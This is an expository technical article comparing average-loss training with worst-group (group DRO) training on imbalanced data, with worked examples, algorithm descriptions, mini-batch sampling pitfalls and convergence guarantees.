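# Training on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss: speed, accuracy and cost on imbalanced data

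## Average loss and worst-group loss: the two training objectives

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that give good predictions. "Good" usually means having a low average error, so the training program measures the model's error on every example, takes the mean, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This is average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

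Worst-group training divides the examples into groups, such as one per language or disease, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the highest average loss among the groups. When the groups are defined in advance, the method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

The two objectives can favour very different models. If one group makes up 1% of the data, a model can fail on nearly all of that group and still have a low average loss. Whether that is a problem depends on what the model is for.

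### Loss, gradients and batches

The loss on a single example is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct answer, called the label. With squared loss, the simplest kind, a prediction of 0.7 for a label of 1 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

To lower the loss, the program computes its gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. In each update, the program slightly decreases the parameters with positive rates and increases those with negative rates, which lowers the loss if the changes are small enough. Computing the gradient over the full dataset for each update would be slow, so the program normally uses a mini-batch, a small random subset of the data. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the usual size as 10 to 1,000 examples. With 1,000 training examples and mini-batches of 50, twenty updates make one epoch,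 a full pass through the data.

A sample of 50 examples out of 1,000 can guide training because the program draws them at random. If it draws each example separately from the same source, the draws are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Google calls this the "ideal gas of machine learning", an idealisation that real data almost never meet. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, point out that the gradient on a randomly drawn example equals, on average, the gradient of the mean loss over the whole dataset. They add that this does not hold for a maximum of losses, which is why worst-group training needs its own algorithms.

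### The two objectives

Take n training examples, sorted into k groups so that each example belongs to exactly one. Write θ for the parameters, n₁, …, nₖ for the group sizes, and L₁(θ), …, Lₖ(θ) for the mean loss in each group. Average-loss training solves

minimise over θ: (n₁/n)·L₁(θ) + … + (nₖ/n)·Lₖ(θ)

This is just the mean over all n examples, written group by group, since a group's mean times its size is the group's total. Worst-group training solves

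minimise over θ: max { L₁(θ), …, Lₖ(θ) }

Xu and Xuan (2018), in *Nonlinear Regression without i.i.d. Assumption*, call the worst-group loss the max-mean loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) derives the problem of minimizing this loss, for groups of equal size, as a special case of a more general problem.

A group can be any labelled part of the data. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define each group by a label and a misleading feature. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, which makes four groups, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The average objective gives those 56 images a combined weight of about 1.2%. The worst-group objective gives them all of the weight when their mean loss is the highest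 of the four groups, and none otherwise. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, group patients by the combination of medical tests they received. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training prompts by difficulty.

### The same objective with group weights

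An all-or-nothing maximum is awkward to work with, and there is a second way to write it. Give each group a weight, q₁, …, qₖ, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. Then

max { L₁(θ), …, Lₖ(θ) } = max over q of q₁·L₁(θ) + … + qₖ·Lₖ(θ)

A weighted mean can't exceed the largest value in it, so the right side is at most the left. Putting all the weight on the worst group gives exactly the largest group loss, so the right side is also at least the left, and the two are equal. For example, with group losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, equal weights give about 0.53, weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.79, and putting all the weight on the third group gives the maximum, 0.9.

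Worst-group training is therefore a minimum over models of a maximum over weights:

minimise over θ, maximise over q: q₁·L₁(θ) + … + qₖ·Lₖ(θ)

Average-loss training fixes q at the groups' shares of the training data, while worst-group training chooses the q that maximizes the current model's expected loss. Konti and colleagues read each q as a mix of groups that the model might encounter in use. For example, if doctors order different tests next year, the training shares may no longer describe the patients. Whatever the new mix, the model's expected loss cannot exceed its expected loss on the worst group. This guarantee does not cover new groups or changes within existing ones.

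The worst-group loss is never below the average loss, so a low worst-group loss is a stronger result than an equally low average loss. The two objectives can still lead to the same model. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler note that a model with zero loss on every example minimises both the average loss and the maximum loss over single examples. The same argument applies to groups. The objectives can lead to different models only if the model cannot fit every example or something prevents it from doing so. This is a significant restriction, because large neural networks can often fit all their training data.

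The way the data is divided into groups also matters a lot. Worst-group loss equals the average loss when there is only one group, and the largest loss on any example when each example is its own group. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler warn that in the second case one outlier can make the minimiser meaningless. Named groups of reasonable size fall between these extremes. One mislabelled photograph in a group of 56 still affects the group's loss, but it does not determine the result alone.

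Konti and colleagues raise a different objection, that a high group loss may only mean the group is hard. Suppose group A has a loss of 0.6 and no model could get it below 0.55, while group B has a loss of 0.4 and could reach 0.1. Worst-group training puts all the weight on A, where there is almost nothing to gain. They propose subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss attainable for that group, which leaves an excess loss of 0.05 for A and 0.3 for B. This can change which group is the worst, but it has no effect on average-loss training because it only shifts the average by a constant.

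### Imbalanced data, split batches and a changed objective

An imbalanced dataset, a batch that is not i.i.d., and a new training objective are separate things, and any of them can occur without the others.

A dataset can be imbalanced in its classes, its groups or both. Google gives the example of a dataset with a million negative labels and ten positive ones. Classes can be imbalanced even when all groups are the same size. For example, if one of twenty groups of a thousand contains only rare cases and the other nineteen contain none, rare cases make up just 5% of the data.

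Splitting a batch by group does not change the average-loss objective if the group means are weighted by group size. Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples contains 900 from group A, with a mean loss of 0.1, and 100 from group B, with a mean loss of 0.9. Neither group is an i.i.d. draw from the whole dataset, but the weighted average of their means, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, is exactly the mean over the 1,000 examples and has the same gradient. Similarly, Xu and Xuan write the baseline loss in their eyeglasses experiment as a double sum over 20 groups of 1,000 pictures, which is still the ordinary mean over 20,000.

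If the batch's loss is instead the maximum of the group losses, it becomes 0.9, and the update follows only group B's gradient. Taking the maximum changes the training objective, which splitting the batch into groups does not do on its own.

Averaging the two group means equally gives 0.5 and raises group B's weight from 10% to 50%. This objective lies between average-loss and worst-group training, and it can be used without being named. *Universal representations* (2017) trains one network on several image datasets by taking batches from each in turn. Every dataset is visited equally often whatever its size, so this in effect weights the datasets' losses equally.

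Batch composition can also affect accuracy, even when the objective is unchanged. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current mini-batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. *Batch Renormalization* (2017) reports an experiment with mini-batches of 32 images, two for each of 16 labels chosen at random from 1,000. Test accuracy was much lower than with i.i.d. mini-batches, although the loss function was the same. Even the training accuracy, 72.8%, was below the test accuracy with i.i.d. mini-batches. If a comparison uses one kind of batch for the worst-group method and another for the baseline, some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the batches rather than the objective.

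### An example with one adjustable number

A simple example has 20 groups of equal size. Every label in one group is 1 (positive), and every label in the other 19 is 0 (negative). The model outputs the same number p for every input, so p is its only parameter. Under squared loss, the positive group's mean loss is (1 − p)² and each negative group's is p².

The average loss is 0.05 × (1 − p)² + 0.95 × p², which simplifies to 0.0475 + (p − 0.05)². It is lowest at p = 0.05, the share of positive examples. The worst-group loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where the positive and negative groups have equal losses. Below 0.5, the positive group has the highest loss, which falls as p rises. Above 0.5, the negative groups have the highest loss, which grows with p.

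| Constant output p | Loss, positive group | Loss, each negative group | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 (lowest average) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 (lowest worst-group) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.5375 | 0.5625 |

Worst-group training cuts the rare group's loss from 0.9025 to 0.25. It also raises the loss of each of the other 19 groups a hundredfold, from 0.0025 to 0.25, and the average loss more than fivefold. This may well be worthwhile if a missed positive is a missed tumour, but it clearly isn't if all 20 groups matter in proportion to their size.

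If the positive group has weight w and the negative groups share the rest, the best constant prediction is p = w. Average-loss training has w = 0.05, while the worst-group answer corresponds to w = 0.5, ten times the positive group's share of the data. Keeping all the weight on the positive group would give p = 1 and a loss of 1 on every negative group, which is worse than where training began. The weights therefore have to adjust as the model changes. Giving the groups equal weights would not help, because they are equal in size and the plain average already weights them equally.

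The example is deliberately extreme because a model with a constant output cannot distinguish positives from negatives. A model that could use a feature separating the two would reach zero loss in every group, and the two objectives would no longer conflict. Lower worst-group loss also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. If outputs above 0.5 count as "positive" and the rest as "negative", then p = 0.05 and p = 0.5 both classify every example as negative, which is correct for 95% of the examples and for none of the rare group.

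### Measuring accuracy and speed

Accuracy is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly. It can be almost useless on imbalanced data. In Google's example, snow falls on 25 days in a century, and a model that always predicts "no snow" is 99.93% accurate even though it misses every snowy day.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups. It defines average accuracy as the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by the groups' sizes in the training data. The choice of weights matters when the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. A model with 98% accuracy on a group that makes up 95% of the training data and 60% on the remaining 5% has an average accuracy of 96.1% with training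 weights. On a test set with equal numbers from both groups, it would get 79% of answers right. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable estimate. They then reported average accuracy with the training weights.

Speed is harder to define because it can be measured in updates, examples or computing time, and a method can need fewer updates than another but more examples. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) presents one algorithm that draws an example from every group at each update and another that draws only one example per update. With 20 groups, 1,000 updates use 20,000 examples in the first algorithm and 1,000 in the second.

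Computing time accounts for how long each update takes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which sets out the rules of the AlgoPerf speed benchmark, accepts counting steps as convenient when every step takes the same amount of time, but rejects it for a contest in which entrants may redefine a step. AlgoPerf instead times each method on fixed hardware until the model reaches a set target on held-out data. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) rescored 13 AlgoPerf entries by number of updates instead of time. Single-worker DiLoCo and one version of Muon, which both have time-consuming updates, scored slightly better by updates than by time.

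Comparing the speed of two methods also requires measuring both with the same loss. In the 20-group example, the model with p = 0.05 has an average loss of 0.0475 and a worst-group loss of 0.9025 at the same moment. If a plot shows one method's average loss beside the other's worst-group loss, the steeper curve may not belong to the model that is learning faster.

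## How the worst-group loss is minimised on mini-batches

When training on the average loss, the main choice at each update is the step size. Training on the worst-group loss also requires choosing which groups to evaluate and how much weight to give each one. The least demanding algorithms use about as much compute per update as ordinary training, while the most demanding one covered here needs a separate gradient for every group.

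### Stepping on the largest loss

The most literal method computes every group's mean loss, finds the largest and takes a gradient step on that group alone. In the earlier example with 20 groups and a single output p, suppose p starts at 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. The positive group has the largest loss, with gradient −2(1 − p) = −1.9, so the first update raises p to 0.24. Two more updates raise it to 0.39 and 0.51. The negative groups then have the largest loss, and the next update lowers p to 0.41. p continues to cross 0.5 and eventually alternates between about 0.44 and 0.56. The worst-group loss is 0.31 at both values, compared with the best attainable value of 0.25. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation, but eliminating it requires a step size that shrinks towards zero.

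The method also wastes computation, because with 20 groups of 1,000 examples, it evaluates 20,000 examples but trains on only 1,000. An earlier group DRO algorithm also picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

### A direction computed from every group's gradient

Xu and Xuan avoid the back-and-forth by looking at all the groups before choosing a direction. Write d for a proposed change in the parameters. If d is small, group g's new loss is roughly its current loss plus ⟨∇L_g, d⟩, where ∇L_g is the group's gradient and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up. The method picks the d that solves

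minimise over d: max over g of { L_g + ⟨∇L_g, d⟩ } + ½‖d‖²

The last term, half the squared length of d, keeps the change small. Without it, the problem may have no minimum, because linear functions can decrease without bound.

This problem has as many unknowns as the model has parameters, which is far too many for a standard solver. It has an equivalent form, however, in which the only unknowns are the group weights:

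minimise over q: ½‖q₁∇L₁ + … + qₖ∇Lₖ‖² − (q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as before. This is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle quickly when it is small. Its first term favours weights that make the groups' gradients partly cancel, so a group whose loss the step would otherwise increase also gets some weight. Its second term favours groups with high losses. The direction is d = −(q₁∇L₁ + … + qₖ∇Lₖ), an ordinary gradient step on a weighted loss.

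A line search sets the step length by halving it until the largest group loss falls. Xu and Xuan prove that a short enough step always lowers this loss unless d is zero, in which case no direction lowers it at first order.

In the 20-group example at p = 0.05, the programme gives the positive group a weight of 0.275 and the negative groups 0.725 between them. The combined gradient is 0.275 × (−1.9) + 0.725 × 0.1 = −0.45, so d = 0.45, and a full step lands exactly on the best value, p = 0.5. This shows how the extra information helps, but the example favours the method because the difference between the two losses, 1 − 2p, is linear in p here.

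The algorithm needs a separate gradient for each group. With 20 groups and a network of 25 million parameters, it has to compute and combine 20 gradients holding 500 million numbers in all. In a deep network, this takes most of the time. Xu and Xuan argue that the algorithm is fast for deep networks because the quadratic programme has only as many unknowns as there are groups, but this only makes the programme itself fast to solve. Their image experiment used a network with a single hidden layer.

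Their proofs also assume exact group losses. On small random batches, the line search would compare two noisy estimates of the largest group loss, and a step that lowers this loss on the batch might raise it on the full groups.

### Weights that grow with the loss

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group from one update to the next and changes it gradually. With k groups, an update goes as follows:

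1. Draw a group g, each with probability 1/k, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25, η is 0.01 and the drawn example has a loss of 1. Its group's weight rises to 0.25 × 1.01005 = 0.2525, or 0.2519 after renormalising. One update changes the weight very little, but the updates compound, and each weight ends up proportional to exp(η × the sum of all losses recorded for that group). If one group's loss stays at 0.9 and another's at 0.1, the first has 2.2 times the weight of the second after 100 draws of each, and 55 times after 500.

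Because the weights depend on the sum of past losses, random errors in single losses mostly cancel, and one odd example cannot change the weights much. But a group that has caught up keeps its high weight until the others have accumulated as much loss. The step size η controls how strongly the accumulated losses affect the weights. At zero the groups keep equal weights, which is balanced sampling, and at very large values the algorithm comes close to picking one group at a time.

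Step 1 can draw groups uniformly because the weights enter in step 4. Each group is drawn with probability 1/k and weighted by q_g when it is drawn, so the average update follows the gradient of q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ, scaled down by k. Using the example that has just changed q_g adds a distortion, which is small when η is small. In their convergence proof, Sagawa and colleagues make this exact by recording k times the loss for the group drawn and zero for the rest, which gives the correct loss on average for every group.

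In practice, training used mini-batches of 128 images or 32 texts, with momentum, which blends each gradient with earlier ones. For the same number of epochs, the run time was within 5% of that of ordinary training, because computing losses and gradients takes nearly all the time.

The rule has a known weakness. If one group always has the highest loss, its weight keeps growing until the other groups have almost none. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, ran into this with speech recognition in several languages, where long recordings have high losses even when the transcripts are good. Their rule divides the loss by the group's current weight plus a constant s:

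multiply q_g by exp(η × L_g / (q_g + s)), then renormalise

With s = 0.1 and equal losses, a group with weight 0.8 has its loss divided by 0.9, while a group with weight 0.1 has its loss divided by 0.2, so the smaller weight catches up. The weights settle where q_g + s is proportional to the loss. For group losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, that gives weights of about 0.06, 0.31 and 0.63, whereas using only the largest loss gives 0, 0 and 1. The objective is therefore deliberately softer than the worst-group loss. As s grows, the rule returns to the form of the original.

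### Mixed batches and the cost of an update

Many implementations skip the separate draws by group. They take an ordinary random batch, average the losses within each group that appears in it, and apply the exponential rule to these averages. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) presents standard group DRO in this form. The parameter update then uses the gradient of the weighted sum of the group averages, which takes a single backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) because the weights are already fixed.

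Implementations of group DRO differ in how they weight groups. The version in the software library GOOD resets every group's weight to one for each batch, so losses from earlier batches don't affect the weights. With the documentation's example value of 0.1, a group with a loss of 0.9 gets only about 8% more weight than a group with a loss of 0.1. This is close to weighting the groups equally, and someone who reads "group DRO" in a results table would probably expect more emphasis on the worst group.

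The table compares the work per update, for k groups with b examples from each, or for a mini-batch of B examples in total.

| Method | Losses evaluated | Gradients | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss only | k × b examples | one, on b examples | finding the maximum |
| Xu and Xuan | k × b examples, again for each trial step | k, on b examples each | quadratic programme with k unknowns |
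| Sagawa and colleagues | B examples | one, on B examples | updating k weights |
| Mixed batch | B examples | one, on B examples | group averages, updating k weights |

If evaluating the losses on b examples takes one unit of compute, computing their gradient typically takes about two. With 20 groups, an update on the largest loss therefore takes about 22 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary update on b examples, although both use the gradient from only b examples. Training on the largest loss would have to finish in about one-seventh as many updates to use no more compute than ordinary training.

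### Groups that are missing from the batch

Mixed batches are convenient and take little compute, but they work badly for rare groups, which are usually the reason for using worst-group training.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues group by hair colour and gender. Its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. A random batch of 128 images contains none of them with probability (1 − 0.0085)¹²⁸, about 33%. Another 37% of batches contain exactly one, so the group's loss is estimated from a single photograph. In the Waterbirds data, a random batch of 128 misses the smallest group 22% of the time. Of the three datasets, MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, has the highest rate. Its smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples, and a random batch of 32 misses it 79% of the time.

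If the code records a loss of zero for an absent group, that group's weight stays the same while the others grow, and renormalising then shrinks it. Over many batches, the group gains weight as if its loss were its true loss times the share of batches it appears in. For MultiNLI's smallest group that share is 21%, so a true loss of 1.0 has the same effect as a constant loss of 0.21. A common group with a loss of only 0.3 will eventually outweigh it, and the algorithm will favour the wrong group. The gradient underweights a rare group in the same way, because the group contributes nothing to it when absent.

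Drawing groups uniformly gives rare groups the same chance of being sampled as common ones, but when there are many groups, a mini-batch can still miss some. Sagawa and colleagues ran one experiment on CelebA with 64 groups. If each of the 128 examples in a mini-batch comes from a group chosen uniformly at random, any given group is missing from 13% of mini-batches. Taking exactly two examples from each group would ensure that every group appears.

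### Why the largest estimate is too high

Even when a mini-batch contains every group, each group's mean loss on the batch is only an estimate, and the largest of these estimates tends to exceed the true worst-group loss. If two groups both have a true loss of 0.5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected maximum is 0.5 + 0.1/√π, or about 0.556. With ten such groups, it is about 0.65. Four times as many examples per group would halve the errors and the bias.

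The maximum also determines which group supplies the gradient, and choosing the wrong group does more harm than slightly overestimating the loss. If the true losses are 0.5 and 0.4, with the same errors, the method uses the gradient of the group with the lower loss 24% of the time. Groups with few examples make this worse because their estimates are noisier. If 20 groups have the same true loss but one has a far noisier estimate than the rest, that group will have the highest estimated loss almost half the time, compared with one time in 20 if all the estimates were equally noisy.

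Adjustable weights mostly avoid this. If the program fixes the weights before it looks at the batch, errors in the group losses cancel on average in the weighted sum. If it recomputes the weights from scratch on each batch, the errors no longer fully cancel, and what remains grows in proportion to how strongly the weights react to that batch.

### What batch size does to the bias

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured how this kind of bias changes with batch size. They study robust training without named groups, where the weights apply to single examples. One of their objectives is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the chosen fraction of examples that have the highest losses. Another allows unequal weights but applies a penalty, called the χ² penalty, that grows with the square of their deviation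 from equal weights.

Here the bias goes in the opposite direction, and small batches underestimate the robust loss on average. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 1, the rest have zero, and the objective is the mean over the worst 1%, so its true value is 1. A batch of 10 usually contains no hard examples, and the expected estimate is about 0.10. It rises to 0.63 for a batch of 100 and about 0.88 for a batch of 1,000. A mixed batch that misses the worst group also underestimates the loss, so in worst-group training on mixed batches, missing groups can bias the estimate downward while noisy group losses bias it upward.

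Levy and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for CVaR and 1/n for the χ² penalty, where n is the batch size. In their experiments, the bias affected the final loss much less than these bounds allow, and mostly only slightly for batches above 10. They trained linear classifiers on features from existing networks, once on ImageNet photographs and once on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. The table shows what it took to get within 2% of the best training loss under the χ² penalty.

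| Batch size | ImageNet: epochs | ImageNet: minutes | Digits: epochs | Digits: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 | not reached | not reached |
| 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 | 104 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| Full dataset | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |

Between batch sizes of 50 and 5,000, the number of epochs hardly changes, and larger batches save time mainly because the computer processes more examples in parallel. A batch of 10 was not enough for the digits, which are the closest case to a rare group because 1% of the characters are typed.

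Levy and colleagues also tried an estimator that removes nearly all the bias by combining batches of random sizes. Accepting some bias worked better, because this estimator's gradients varied so much more that it did not get within 2% on either dataset during the runs.

For named groups, the batch size that matters is the number of examples from each group. If a batch of 128 contains one blond man, the loss for blond men is estimated from a single example.

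### Drawing by group, and correcting for the draw

A direct way to ensure that no group is missing from a batch is to take the same number of examples from every group. A batch of 128 CelebA images then has 32 from each of the four groups. But this repeats images from small groups many times. Over about 1,270 batches, the length of one ordinary epoch, each photograph of a blond man appears about 29 times, which makes it easier for a large network to memorise those photographs.

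When there are many groups, the system may not be able to supply an example from each one at every update. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, give the example of content moderation, where the number of items human reviewers can label changes over time. Their algorithm takes any number r of examples per update, from a single example to one from every group. It draws one group according to the current weights and r − 1 others at random from the rest.

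Each group's score is one minus its loss, for losses between 0 and 1, and a group with a low total score gets a high weight. Because only some groups are in each draw, the algorithm divides an observed score by the group's chance of being drawn, which is q_g + (1 − q_g)(r − 1)/(k − 1) for group g. With k = 20 groups, r = 5 and a weight q_g of 0.05, the chance is 0.25, so the observed score is multiplied by four. A group outside the draw is given a score of zero, so the estimate equals the group's true score on average. When r is 1, the algorithm adds a small constant to the chance to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, which introduces a little bias.

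The model's update uses only the example from the group drawn according to the weights. This update doesn't need to be multiplied by q_g, because groups with high weights are already drawn more often.

The same idea would correct the zero-loss error in mixed batches. MultiNLI's smallest group appears in 21% of batches of 32, so the program would divide the group's loss by 0.21 whenever it appears. The loss would then be correct on average, but each appearance would count nearly five times as much, and the weights would fluctuate more.

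Bartelds and colleagues instead draw each batch from a single language, with about 50 seconds of audio in total so that the losses are comparable. The program saves the losses and updates the group weights only after every language has appeared, averaging the losses of any that came up more than once. This ensures that no group is missing from an update, but it delays the updates. With 20 equally likely groups, it would take 72 batches on average to see them all. They also multiply each loss by the number of groups, k. When the group weights are equal, this cancels the factor of 1/k, so the learning rate from ordinary training still works.

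### Running averages of the group losses

Fodeh and colleagues work with messages between patients and clinicians, where the most common label has 930 annotations and the rarest 26. They list missing groups and noisy batch losses among the reasons why group DRO becomes unstable on such data. Their remedy for the noise is to keep a running average of each group's loss. Write L̂_g for the group's mean loss on the current batch and ρ for a number between 0 and 1. Then

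new average = (1 − ρ) × old average + ρ × L̂_g, if group g is in the batch

new average = old average, if it is not

The first time a group appears, its average is L̂_g. With ρ = 0.1 and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average settles at about 23% of the single-batch value. This lowers the expected maximum in the example with two equal groups from 0.556 to about 0.513.

Averaging makes the estimate slower to change. With ρ = 0.1, it reflects roughly the last ten batches containing the group. If the group appears in 21% of batches, those ten are spread over nearly 50 batches, during which the model may have changed a lot.

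In STaR-DRO, a group missing from the batch keeps its old running average but still loses weight relative to the groups that are present, just as in the simpler algorithm. The program divides the running averages of the groups in the batch by their weighted mean and passes the results to the weight update, where missing groups get a signal of zero. Using the stored averages for missing groups as well would fix this, though they could be out of date.

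STaR-DRO changes the weight update too. The exponential rule never brings a weight to exactly zero, so even easy groups keep some weight. In one simple setting, the new rule adds a multiple of each group's signal to its weight, then subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, so that the final weights sum to one. Groups that are rarely difficult end up with a weight of zero. The final multipliers on the loss are capped and can only raise a group's importance above the ordinary level.

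### Noisy group losses with an Adam-like step

Most neural networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, whereas much of the theory of robust training assumes plain gradient steps and exact group losses. To address this mismatch, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm called ALSO in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*. It takes ordinary mixed batches, uses an Adam step for the parameters and updates the group weights exponentially.

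Two additions keep the weights steady. A penalty pulls them back towards a starting distribution, usually equal weights, which stops them collapsing onto one group. Before each step, the algorithm also replaces the latest gradient and group losses with twice their latest values minus the previous ones, which damps the circling that occurs as the model and the weights react to each other. Updating the weights takes simple arithmetic on k numbers, and Feoktistov and colleagues measured an insignificant overhead compared with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

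To handle groups missing from a batch, ALSO sums each group's losses in the batch and multiplies the sum by k/B, without dividing by the number of the group's examples there. An absent group contributes zero, but its contribution is still correct on average because it is larger when a batch contains several of the group's examples.

But this estimates the group's mean loss multiplied by k and by the group's share of the data, not the mean loss itself. For the blond men in CelebA, that factor is 4 × 0.0085, or 0.034. A group with 1% of the data and a loss of 1 then gets a lower estimate than a group with 50% of the data and a loss of 0.1. Feoktistov and colleagues chose the scaling so that equal weights reproduce average-loss training exactly, but with groups of unequal size the result is not worst-group training. Dividing each group's sum by its share of the data would restore worst-group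 training but make the estimates for rare groups noisier. When the groups are equal in size, as in Xu and Xuan's experiment, the two objectives are the same apart from the penalty.

As printed in the ALSO paper, the main algorithm omits a minus sign that appears in the simpler algorithm before it. Followed literally, it would lower the weights of groups with high losses, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

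### Batch normalisation with grouped batches

Single-group batches solve some of these problems but can cause another in networks with batch normalisation. During training, such a network subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. In use, it normally relies on running averages from training.

Suppose an internal value averages 0 in group A and 4 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If each training batch contains a single group, batch normalisation gives both groups a mean of 0. When the model is used, normalisation relies on running averages instead. The running standard deviation is 1, and the running mean is 2 if the groups came up equally often in training. Group A then averages −2 and group B +2, and the later layers were not trained on inputs with these averages. If the groups differ by label, normalisation during training has also removed the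 difference that separates the labels.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Batch Renormalization*, which trained an image classifier on batches built from pairs of images with the same label. Test accuracy was 67%, against 78.3% with i.i.d. batches. It improved when the test batches also contained pairs and the network normalised with the means and standard deviations of those test batches, which suggests that the network had adapted to the make-up of its training batches. Each training batch still mixed images from up to 16 labels. A batch from a single group is more extreme and could well reduce accuracy further, but the experiment did not test this.

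Another drawback of splitting a mixed batch and normalising each group separately is that the pieces are small. In another of the paper's experiments, normalising over sets of 4 images instead of 32 lowered accuracy to 74.2%, even though training ran for 210,000 updates rather than 130,000.

The paper's remedy uses the running averages to correct the normalised values during training, so that they match what the network will compute after training. The program treats the correction as a constant when it computes gradients, and phases it in after the first 5,000 updates. With sets of 4 images, this raised accuracy to 76.5% in 130,000 updates. The abstract reports substantially better results than standard batch normalisation on batches that are not i.i.d.

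A simpler precaution is to put examples from all groups into each batch, normalise them together, and apply the group weights only to the losses. Networks that normalise each example separately, such as the BERT language model Sagawa and colleagues used for MultiNLI, do not have this problem.

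## What proofs say about training speed

The total computation for training is the computation per update times the number of updates. Mathematicians can prove limits on the number of updates needed, but mostly for models much simpler than neural networks. In their results, the error ε is the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss possible with any allowed parameter values. The loss used is the average loss for average-loss training and the worst group's loss for worst-group training, so the two guarantees are not directly comparable.

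### Guarantees for convex losses

Most of these results require a convex loss, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph. Gradient steps on such a loss cannot get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but neural networks generally do not.

Stochastic gradient descent on the average loss takes each gradient step using one randomly drawn example. If the loss is convex, the error after T updates is on the order of 1/√T. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, so halving the error takes four times as many.

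For worst-group training with k groups, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

expected error ≤ 2k × √(10 × (A²G² + B² log k) / T)

Here A is the largest allowed length of the parameter vector, G the largest gradient and B the largest loss. Solving for T gives on the order of k² log k / ε² updates, each using one example.

The factor k appears outside the square root because the proof uses k times the loss of the group drawn. With k = 20 groups and losses between 0 and 1, each of these values can range from 0 to 20, and the bound grows with the largest possible value.

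Both algorithms in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* reduce the number of examples required to about k log k / ε². One uses an example from every group at each update, so its loss estimates don't have to be multiplied by k, and its error is of order √(log k / T). The other uses one example per update, from a group chosen according to the current weights, which makes its loss estimates slightly biased but greatly reduces their fluctuations. It needs k times as many updates as the first but no more examples. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, reach the same order for the expected error by capping the enlarged estimates, a fairly small change to the algorithm that removes the extra factor of k.

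Little further improvement is possible in the worst case. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) shows that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind with fewer than order k/ε² examples. The upper bound is larger than this lower bound only by a factor of log k.

*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes an experiment, based on a lower-bound proof, that shows what makes worst-group problems hard. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and its worst-group loss is the larger of 0.25 + 0.05θ and 0.25 + 0.05(1 − θ). The best choice, θ = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.275, and even the worst choice gives only 0.3. With only noisy individual losses, an algorithm needs about 1/ε² samples to detect a difference of ε between two averages, and it may have to do this for each of the k groups. The paper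 is mainly about a form of sparsity that lets algorithms improve on the worst-case rate.

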